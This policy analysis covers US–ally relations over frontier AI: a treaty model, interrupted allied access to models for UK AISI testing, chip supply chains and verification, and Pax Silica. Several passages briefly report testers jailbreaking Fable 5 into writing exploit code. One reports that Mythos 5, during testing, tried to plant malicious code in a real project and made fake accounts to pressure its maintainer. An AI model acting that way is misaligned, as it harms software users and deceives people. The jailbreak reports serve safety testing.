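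People who distrust the United States may still want to work with it. In the October survey, 62% of EU respondents favoured closer ties with the United States whichever administration was in office, and 61% wanted it to keep or increase its forces in Europe. *Home alone* (Kobzová and Zerka, 2026) reports a similar mixture in a May poll of 19,481 people in 15 European countries. In every country polled, a majority thought the Americans would not help if their country were attacked. Only 11% of respondents called the United States an ally, half the share in November 2024, but half called it a "necessary partner".

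None of these surveys included a question about an AI agreement, and the officials who would negotiate one know much more than the average respondent. Public opinion matters mainly because parliaments would have to approve a binding treaty and ministers would have to defend it to voters. That could be hard in Germany. Körber-Stiftung's *How Germany and other middle powers see a changing world* reports that 83% of Germans want their country to stay neutral between the United States and China. (The pollster Forsa interviewed about 1,500 eligible voters in September, according to DW's *Weapons, war and wavering trust* (2026).) A German government could more easily defend an AI agreement that included China than one that looked like siding with the United States.

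### The country or the administration

If the doubts concern only Trump, a successor could restore *q* quickly. German trust recovered after his first term, with 72% calling the United States a reliable partner in 2021, shortly after he left office, and 83% a year later. German opinion of the relationship has also changed with the president. Körber-Stiftung's *The Berlin Pulse 2025/26* reports that 21% of Germans call relations good, down from 74% under Joe Biden. Most respondents in Kobzová and Zerka's poll expected relations to improve once Trump had gone, and that expectation had barely changed in a year.

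Others think the damage will outlast him. In *With, Without, Against Washington*, a study from a German foreign policy institute, Lippert and Mair argue that Europe can no longer rely on the alliance and that the old partnership will not return, whoever the next president is.

Another Pew analysis gives this view some support by showing that goodwill toward the United States now depends more on its president. Schulman (2026), in *International views of the U.S. and its president are increasingly correlated*, measured how closely people's opinion of the country matched their confidence in its president. Across 23 countries, the median correlation rose from 0.31 in 2017 to 0.55 in 2026 (1 would be a perfect match). Among Poles who had no confidence in Trump, the share with a positive view of the United States fell from 70% to 31% over the same period.

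The distrust may not be permanent. Schulman notes that opinions of the president and of the country were also closely linked under George W. Bush, and they had separated again by 2017. A close link could even help a popular successor, because approval of the new president would carry over to the country. The bigger problem is that an AI agreement has to last through several presidencies, and partners can infer little about the next president from good relations with the current one.

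For a rough idea of how serious that problem is, suppose in the model that the United States never leaves between presidential elections but has an even chance of leaving after each one. That is about the same as a steady *q* of 0.84. With the original payoffs, complying is better than cheating even in the last year before a possible exit, when complying is worth 6.6 and cheating is worth 4. It is still better if cheating takes two years to discover, but not if it takes three. Partners would therefore need to believe only that an American promise would normally last through a presidential term, not that it was permanent, but they would also need to find out about violations fairly quickly.

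### Treaties, laws and inspectors

Ratification gives partners less assurance than its formality suggests. Two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty, which normally takes votes from both parties, so ratification is good evidence of broad support when the United States joins. But the Constitution does not say how the country leaves a treaty, and presidents have withdrawn on their own authority. Trump, for example, ordered the United States to leave the climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

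Domestic law can make it harder for a government to leave an agreement. The legal scholar Helfer describes how a South African court overturned the government's notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court, so the country remained a member. In 2023, the US Congress passed a law that bars a president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar law for an AI agreement would make withdrawal harder, but it could not make a president carry out the agreement with any energy. The United States is still in NATO, yet most Europeans in the May poll doubted that it would defend them.

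A law that applied directly to American developers might be more durable than one that applied to the president, since companies would have to obey it until Congress repealed it, though the government would still decide how strictly to enforce it. An American administration might even want such constraints on its successors. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* sets out a model in which uncertainty about future domestic policy makes an international agreement attractive but also creates the risk that a country will break it. A president who worried that the next one would be reckless with AI would therefore have a reason to sign an agreement.

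An international tribunal is another possibility. Brewster (2013) describes the conventional view that a formal ruling makes breaking an agreement more damaging for a government because it establishes and publicises the breach. This works only on a government that cares about future agreements, and an administration that regards most of them as a burden would lose little that it valued.

Inspection can shorten the time during which a country benefits from cheating. In the model, a country that thinks its partner is equally likely to leave or stay in any given year (*q* = 0.5) would cheat if discovery took a year. It would comply if inspectors found violations within six months, because the threshold then falls to 0.28. A notice period for leaving also helps, provided that inspectors keep their access until it ends. The other countries then have time to adjust and are not left complying alone,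 which accounts for the difference between 0.68 and 0.56 in the table.

Good inspection could therefore replace a good deal of trust, but the United States would first have to admit inspectors to data centres run by its leading companies. Inspection also would not stop a country that had complied fully for years from withdrawing after a notice period and training again with all the chips it had kept. Partners worried about that would want an agreement that makes restarting slow, for example by keeping part of the hardware in jointly controlled storage. Such terms would protect them more than a warmer relationship with whoever was president when they signed.

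## Access to American models for allied testers and users

Allied governments already rely on an informal American commitment to let their testers examine new AI models before public release. In 2026 Washington interrupted allied access to American models twice. It first barred all foreigners from using two models, and later asked developers to keep new models from British testers in particular.

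### What the testers do

UK AISI has days or weeks to test an unreleased model. It measures what the model could do for an attacker if it had no safeguards, which may require a version with them switched off. It also tries to break the safeguards that ordinary users will face, so that the developer can repair them before release.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published a test of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it at all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute concluded that the model could exploit poorly secured systems, and planned harder tests on networks with active defences.

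Its work on Fable 5 tested the model's safeguards. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, with strong protections added for general use. The Stack quotes one of the testers, Xander Davies, who said that he and a colleague got past those protections within a few hours. After two more days, their method sometimes worked for tasks with several steps. Anthropic released the model anyway. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argues that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It adds that thousands of hours of testing by the US government, UK AISI and others had found none that worked universally.

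This access depends on the developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. The European Union's AI Office does have such powers under the AI Act, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. British testers may therefore get access partly because they lack legal power.

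After the Fable 5 test, a member of the House of Lords asked the government to give the institute power to delay or prevent dangerous launches. The minister replied that existing regulators for each sector were best placed to handle the risks, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record of the debate. A British law requiring tests would also have limited force if US law forbade a company to share a model with British testers, because the company could then obey both governments only by keeping the model out of Britain.

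### The June export controls

Anthropic first offered Mythos only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that use it to find and fix flaws in important software. In early June 2026 it added 150 organisations in over 15 countries to the project, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. It also agreed to give ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos.

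Washington was tightening its own control at the same time. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to voluntarily show their most capable models to the US government before release. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, three bodies, including the National Security Agency, were to set a classified threshold for which models count. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives the review period as 30 days, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying. RUSI's analysis notes that the US government sees the model before any other "trusted partner" does.

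Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received an export control order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software flaws and written code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration code, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously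 when Amazon raised the problem.

Allies objected at once. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access in the middle of important research. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Britain and the European Union lobbied for exemptions, according to *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026). More than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter against the controls.

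The Commerce Department relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. All were American, though their foreign employees could use it too. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions, DW reported.

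Foreign members of Glasswing still had to wait for Mythos 5. UK AISI was testing the model in July, when it tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's October account said nobody was harmed (UK AISI, 2026). ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after Anthropic had released a newer version.

### The September request

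Anthropic released the newer version, Mythos 5.1, to approved Glasswing partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received it beforehand, although comparable American organisations had. It was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that British officials feared a "protectionist" trend among American developers. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic gave no reason for leaving the institute out and did not link the decision to the July incident. Anthropic's launch announcement said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to extend access.

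A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report the next day.

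Unlike the June order, this was a request, and the companies could have refused it. But refusing would have been risky for Anthropic, because the government had just shut down Anthropic's two newest models, and the company had promised expanded early access to future ones as part of the settlement.

The British government avoided a public quarrel, while its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately. Before the White House's role became known, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that the restored access covered Google DeepMind as well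 as Anthropic and OpenAI. Narayan was due to argue in a speech the next day that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, so Britain does not seem to have agreed to stay silent about regulation in return for access.

### What went untested

The record for the year's main models looks like this:

| Model | Release in 2026 | UK AISI's access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Tested both |
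| GPT-6 Astra | Around the start of September | Tested |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear; press reports linked the White House request to them |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Tested |

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that allies certainly lost access to. They probably also lost access to the three models released on 22 September, because *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes these as the models that the White House wanted to review first. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but it lasted 40 days counting from the release of Mythos 5.1.

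UK AISI later regained access to Anthropic's models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, draws on tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The institute had also tested a newer model under a code name, without disclosing the developer. Still, the withholding of Mythos 5.1 was probably not a one-off. The Next Web had written in September that Anthropic's next frontier launch would show whether it was an exception, and Anthropic reportedly withheld that next model, Claude Opus 5.5, as well.

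The direct harm from missing Mythos 5.1 was probably small, because only approved partners could use the model and American evaluators had seen it. But it meant losing a second opinion from UK AISI, which has more capacity than its American counterpart. That is why Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the episode a "worrying precedent". UK AISI can still test a public model after release, but by then users already have access to the model and any dangerous flaws in it. It would also need the developer's help to get a version without safeguards. Longer or more frequent interruptions would be a bigger problem, because Britain passes warnings from these tests to its own companies and regulators.

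### Security policy or hostility

Much of the evidence fits ordinary security policy. A government that learns of a model able to find flaws in widely used software has reason to repair its own systems before others get the model. The September request used the same reasoning as the June executive order, which put the American review first. The export controls also came during a feud between the administration and Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, so they may not have been aimed at allies. One member told the House of Lords that there had been "no sinister or hidden agenda".

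There was no sign of coercion either, since nobody reported Washington demanding anything from Britain in return for access. An American lawyer, Preston Byrne, suggested that British restrictions on online speech were to blame, but he was not speaking for the administration. Exclusion also does not require bad relations, since the United States shut Britain out of its nuclear work in 1946, a year after they won the Second World War as allies.

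But the security argument has gaps. A jailbreak works equally well for users of any nationality, so barring foreigners was an odd response to one. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the June executive order as protecting American technology from "foreign adversaries", but the export controls that followed ten days later treated British hospitals the same as Chinese companies. In September, there was a stronger case for delaying access for foreign companies than for UK AISI, whose testers would have added little risk of a leak. The official's claim about a standing policy is also hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier tests of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had finished first each time.

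Both episodes therefore look like security policy made with little thought for allies, and strain probably contributed to that. An administration on better terms with London might have exempted the British testers from the start, or at least warned them. Instead Britain had to lobby for an exemption. Lobbying by allies appears to have changed Washington's mind in the autumn, but there is no sign that it did so in June.

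The restrictions have ended, but allies are still uncertain about their access. They now know that Washington can withdraw a model overnight and may restore it within weeks, but there are no agreed rules about when it will do either. Governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access at the G7 summit in June but reached no conclusion. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group that could settle such disputes before they escalate.

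### What allies are building

Many politicians concluded in June that their countries needed AI of their own. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but Canada would be wrong to accept the situation without building and diversifying. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, warned of "digital colonization", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promoted a joint effort with India.

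Actual spending is more modest, and much of it predates the cut-off. The British government told the Lords on 16 June that it was investing £1.6 billion. Of this, £500 million goes directly into British AI firms and £1.1 billion into a hardware plan, which includes up to £400 million for buying new types of chips. The minister said that sovereignty meant having "leverage over key parts of the value chain", more than controlling models. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, wanted the government to also fund a British model, which he said would cost millions of pounds rather than billions. That budget would be far too small for a model that could compete with the leading American ones. A group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced that they would design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", but this is still only a plan.

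The European Union began earlier, with an action plan in April 2025 for public computing centres that it calls AI Factories and Gigafactories. The European Commission has since added a "Tech Sovereignty Package", which includes a proposed law on cloud computing and AI. In July 2026 it published a plan to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and to secure access to advanced ones. The EU already operates some of the world's fastest public supercomputers, but *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková et al., 2026) shows that they are built on American and Japanese systems. Nearly every European AI infrastructure project uses chips from the American company Nvidia, and foreign investors, mostly American, finance most of the new AI data centres. A European model trained on this equipment would be safe from an order like the one Anthropic received, but its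 successor would still need American chips.

Some governments have replaced American suppliers in narrower fields. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was dropping the American data-analysis firm Palantir for a French company, and its German counterpart has also changed vendors. Testing bodies are also forming closer ties. The AI Security Institute announced a deeper partnership with its Australian counterpart in May and a joint statement with Germany on 30 June, the day Washington lifted the controls.

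Private users have a quicker option in open-weight models from outside the United States. Alex Stamos, an American security executive, said companies were rushing to sign backup contracts for them. Anyone can download and run such a model, so no government can switch it off and nobody can recall it if it proves dangerous. Chinese companies make many of the most popular open-weight models, and the German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. A restriction meant to keep a capability under control may therefore move some users to models that neither Washington nor its allies control.

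### More developers or more influence

Self-sufficiency could make a later agreement harder to reach. Each new country with a frontier developer adds a government that has to accept a limit on training. If each government had an independent 0.8 probability of accepting, the probability that all would accept would be 0.64 for two governments and 0.41 for four. This overstates the problem, because some governments might join because others had. Inspectors would still have more sites to visit and more secrets to protect.

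New developers also change what their governments want. France was already protecting Mistral from European rules in 2023, when the company was far behind the American leaders. A government that had spent billions on a national model would have even more reason to resist a limit that kept the model in third or fourth place.

The opposing view is that countries without expertise or assets have little say in what the United States and China agree. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, thinks that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". If he is right, allies that do not build something of their own will lose even the influence they have now. Cavanaugh and Camilleri are more hopeful about UK AISI. They think it could act as an honest broker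 on technical questions because it belongs to neither AI superpower, and they suggest that it invest in verification research. Several other testing institutes, including the American one, already use its evaluation software.

Much of this disagreement is about what the money buys. Testing teams, verification tools and specialised hardware give a country expertise and something others need, without adding another frontier developer. A national model that trails the leaders by a year or more gives a country little bargaining power. It might still become dangerously capable eventually, and its government would then have to be party to any limit. The British plans lean towards hardware and selected firms, and the European ones towards public computing capacity that could serve either purpose. For now, neither has produced a developer that an agreement would have to include. Another cut-off,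 especially one lasting months, would strengthen the politicians who want a national model, regardless of how that model would affect the chances of an agreement.

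## Chips, intelligence and markets: what each side can withhold

The United States and China have nearly all the computing power used for frontier models, so in principle they could agree to limit AI training without other countries. Checking such a limit would be much harder without help from American allies. Most advanced AI chips pass through factories in several allied countries before they reach a data centre, and those factories' records are the best available evidence of how many chips exist.

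### Who makes an AI chip

Most AI chips start as American designs, usually Nvidia's. Factories print the circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands sells. ASML ships a few dozen a year. Japanese firms supply about half of the world's wafers, most of the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern, and nearly all the equipment that applies the coating. Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips and packages them with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest.

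TSMC began making advanced Nvidia chips in Arizona in 2025, so the United States may come to depend less on factories in Taiwan. But the Arizona plant still needs Dutch machines and Japanese materials.

The allies depend on American technology too. ASML's best machines use a light source that the company makes in California, and American firms lead in chip design software and in several kinds of factory equipment. The United States claims legal authority over many foreign products made with such technology, which lets it block a Dutch or Taiwanese sale to China, and no ally has comparable power to block American sales.

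### How a treaty could count chips

A counting scheme would start by using ASML's delivery and service records to identify the factories that can make advanced chips and estimate how many wafers they can process. Inspectors at the packaging plant would count the finished chips, give each one an identity and record its buyer and location in a register. Owners would report every later sale or move. Inspectors could then visit data centres and check that a random sample of the registered chips was there. If an owner had secretly moved 1% of its chips, checking 300 of them would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

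Sampling the register can't reveal a chip that was never in it, so inspectors would have to compare the records of different suppliers to find one. Nvidia's B200, for example, carries eight stacks of memory. Suppose the memory makers shipped 80 million stacks in a year, and the register listed 9.5 million B200s. Those would account for 76 million stacks, and the other four million would be enough for 500,000 more chips. The missing stacks might be in a warehouse, assembly might have ruined them, or somebody might have used them in undeclared chips. To find out which, inspectors would need stock and scrap records from Korea and Taiwan.

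Washington could get part of the count from Nvidia's order books, but China is unlikely to accept American figures for American chips. Order books can also leave an honest government wrong about who has the chips. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made component in a Huawei AI processor, although American rules bar Huawei from buying such parts. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese customer whose order matched the component. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei. The designer's paperwork had not shown where the chips would go, and tracing them required the manufacturer's help.

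Chips that China makes for itself are a harder problem. Its factories use less advanced machines, many of which ASML sells and services. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would let Washington stop both the sales and the servicing. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that these machines account for about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue this year, so the Dutch government has a strong commercial reason to oppose the bill.

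Cutting off service could also make a future treaty harder to verify and enforce, which is a reason to oppose it. Under a treaty, the engineers who service these machines could report how intensively a factory was using them, and could be withdrawn as a penalty for cheating. Cutting off service now would slow Chinese chipmaking, but that penalty would no longer be available to deter cheating later. It would also give China more reason to build its own machines, which no ally could count. Supporters of export controls could reply that there is no treaty yet, and that slowing China down is worth more than a penalty nobody may ever need.

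### What allies tell American intelligence

Inspectors can check only the sites they know about. Finding a hidden data centre would take satellite pictures, intercepted messages, purchase records or a human source, and allied agencies contribute to all of these. The closest intelligence-sharing arrangement is the Five Eyes, made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

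Some allies have reportedly begun to withhold intelligence from the United States. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they sometimes no longer passed information to the Americans. They decided case by case, out of concern about political misuse and human rights, but still described working relations as good. The next month CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it believed that American strikes on such boats were illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio disputed the report.

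These limits appear to be narrow. The reported British one covered a single military operation, and the Dutch services gave no figures. There is no public report of an ally withholding intelligence about AI. Washington has also imposed limits, and at least one was more drastic. It stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025. CBS News reported that summer that the director of national intelligence had barred agencies from telling the Five Eyes partners about peace talks between Russia and Ukraine.

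Even narrow limits on intelligence sharing could matter for a treaty on AI. The British and Dutch concerns were about what Washington might do with the information. A report that China had a secret data centre could lead to sanctions, sabotage or worse, so a wary ally might well hesitate to share it. But the allies receive a great deal from American satellites and signals intelligence, and a government that held back too much would risk losing more intelligence than it withheld.

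### What the allies could lose

Allies rely on the United States for much of their defence and for frontier models, and the US government interrupted access to those models twice in 2026. They also rely on US companies for ordinary computing. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market and that European providers had about 15%.

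That dependence became a political issue in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom Trump had placed under sanctions, had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. A year later the Dutch government blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, which runs the country's login system for public services. The government feared that US law could be used to reach data held in the Netherlands, as Gore-Langton reports.

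The two sides' threats would take effect at different speeds. Washington can cut off a model or a cloud account within a day. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, chip factories would keep running the ones they had, and a shortage would take much longer to develop. Taiwan or South Korea could cause a chip shortage within weeks by withholding processors or memory, but they have more to lose than other allies because each faces a hostile neighbour and relies on American protection.

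When China blocked exports of chips made by Nexperia, a Dutch-based company, carmakers around the world ran short within weeks. An ally that withheld chipmaking machines or memory chips to put pressure on Washington would do similar harm to customers in other allied countries.

### Pressure on European rules

American officials have used this dependence in the dispute over European technology law. In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered unfair to American companies. That November Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told European ministers that relief from steel tariffs depended on changes to their digital rules. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed those rules, from entering the country.

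In April 2025 the American mission to the European Union also wrote to the Commission to object to a code of practice under the AI Act. The code explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet the law's requirements, including assessing and reducing severe risks from the most capable models. The Commission published it anyway in July, and the requirements took effect in August.

The Commission did make concessions elsewhere. In a joint statement on trade that August, the European Union agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. In November the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, by up to 16 months. It is hard to say how much American pressure contributed to the proposed delay, because European companies, including ASML and the AI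 developer Mistral, had asked in July for a two-year pause.

The delay matters less than it may seem for severe risks from frontier models, because it applied to particular uses of AI and left the largest developers' duties in place. Enforcement will be a better test, because fining an American company would be much more provocative than publishing a code. The law scheduled the Commission's power to fine these developers to begin in August 2026.

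In mid-2026 a European delegation went to the United States to settle the scope, frequency and level of a regular technology dialogue. Axios reported that the dialogue was expected to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Regnier, the Commission spokesperson, said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

The dialogue could still be useful for safety if both sides choose their words carefully. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that in March 2025 NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. Yet Washington kept policies on high-risk government uses of AI and asked CAISI to test frontier models for dangers to national security. The paper therefore advises Europeans to propose work on catastrophic risk or cybersecurity and to avoid the word "safety". It also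 suggests working with American states, since California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. Working with states would help with sharing information, but a state cannot commit the United States to a limit on training.

### Pax Silica

The United States has had more success recruiting allies for its own project. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI and reduce dependence on China. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, he said the United States must win a race in innovation, market share and supply chains, with American-led systems as "the global default".

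Pax Silica's membership grew quickly. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 20 countries and the European Union as members in late June, including Japan, South Korea, Germany and India. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean notes criticism that the partnership is unfocused, centred on the United States and missing Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

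The European Union joined Pax Silica while Washington was still barring foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, France had objected that Pax Silica was an attempt to "colonize Europe", and the Commission stressed that the founding declaration was not legally binding. The Dutch had attended the launch but waited to sign until other Europeans would sign with them. Their trade minister joined on a trip to Washington made mainly to argue against the MATCH Act. According to Gore-Langton, the Dutch government hoped that looking like a reliable partner would convince Congress that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough.

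### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

The signatories agreed to protect two kinds of assets. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes the first as sensitive technologies, which include goods, software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile power a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications. The declaration also calls for stronger enforcement of each country's own protections and proposes five working groups:

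- policies that favour innovation
- use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- secure ports and industrial hubs
- security and resilience of "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI

The declaration creates no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export controls, as 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out.

No European Union member was among the ten. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported three days before the signing that European governments objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and risks to their freedom to regulate. Some feared that Washington could use broad categories to press them into new restrictions. They had reason to worry, because in its last days the Biden administration had announced a plan to give some EU members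 freer access to American AI chips than others, though Trump withdrew it before it took effect.

The final text met one of these objections with a footnote explaining that for some participants "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence. EU members had authorised the Commission to negotiate on 11 November, but it did not get permission to sign in time. American officials expected the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within the week, but there is no sign that any of them had by early December. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still counted nine partners on 25 November. In *Nederland slaapwandelt de Amerikaanse AI-hegemonie in*, De Leeuw and Rezvani urged the Dutch parliament to use a debate due on 10 December to question the government before it signed.

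The declaration does very little for AI safety. Its two categories of assets and its working groups don't cover model testing, incident reporting or limits on what developers may build. The group on security and resilience comes closest. It might help prevent the theft of model weights, which would reduce misuse, but its stated purpose is to protect the technology rather than people. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published five days before the signing, is about the risks of frontier models and treats them as too large for any one state or company to manage.

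One project related to Pax Silica could eventually help with verification. In August the State Department invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. It would use cryptography to verify shipments, and AI to compare manifests with customs declarations and flag risky cargo. A similar system could track AI chips from factory to data centre, but not what happened to them after delivery. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found the funding unclear. The department spoke of up to $50 million, but the public listing showed an estimated total of zero, and the outlet could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

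The larger obstacle to using Pax Silica for verification is that China would have to trust the count of chips. Allied factories are useful for a treaty partly because they are neither American nor Chinese. If their governments join a partnership whose purpose is to beat China, Beijing has less reason to accept their records. China's foreign ministry responded to the Pax Silica declaration by rejecting closed and exclusive groups in AI.

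### Whether the pressure works

One interpretation of these events is that pressure works. Allies raised their defence spending, the European Union promised to buy American chips, and six of the eight countries that Trump had threatened with tariffs over Greenland in January had joined Pax Silica by late June, all but Denmark and France. If governments give way to threats, Washington could perhaps also get them to open their chip factories to inspectors, should it ever want a treaty.

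Countries that Trump had not threatened over Greenland, such as India and Kazakhstan, also joined, so his threats may have had little influence on decisions to join. Members could hope for investment and more secure supplies, and a non-binding declaration required little of them. When Washington asked for broader commitments in November, the European Union hesitated.

The other interpretation is that pressure uses up goodwill and teaches allies to use what they control. Allies are certainly trying to depend less on the United States. The European Commission expects to choose the builders of up to seven AI Gigafactories in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). On 2 December, European leaders and technology companies signed a joint declaration on strengthening Europe's position in technology, according to the Swedish government's *Deklaration om att stärka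 Europas ställning som en ledande kraft* (Regeringskansliet, 2026). A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI developer Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

There is much less evidence that allies are using their own chokepoints against Washington. No allied government is known to have threatened to withhold lithography machines, materials or memory from the United States. Since 2023 the European Union has had the legal power to restrict trade in response to economic coercion, but it did not use that power even over Greenland. The Dutch government had the most leverage, through ASML, but chose to lobby Congress instead.

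So far, pressure seems to have secured cooperation that was easy for allies to give. It also seems to have encouraged them to look for alternatives, but not to have provoked them into retaliating through the chip supply chain. Easy cooperation would not be enough for a treaty. A chip register would need factories to report accurately for years, and a government that had joined only under threat would have little reason to check their figures closely.

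The next few years could provide better evidence:

| Development | Would suggest that pressure works | Would suggest that it backfires |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Declaration | European governments sign and then adopt shared controls that cost their companies money | They stay out, or sign and change nothing |
| Export licences for chip equipment | The Netherlands and Japan tighten them at Washington's request and keep them tight once the threat has passed | They make supplies to American companies conditional on access to models or lower tariffs |
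| Intelligence | The reported limits end | Limits spread to new subjects, such as Chinese data centres |
| Public contracts | Governments renew American cloud contracts when they have a workable alternative | They pay more to switch |

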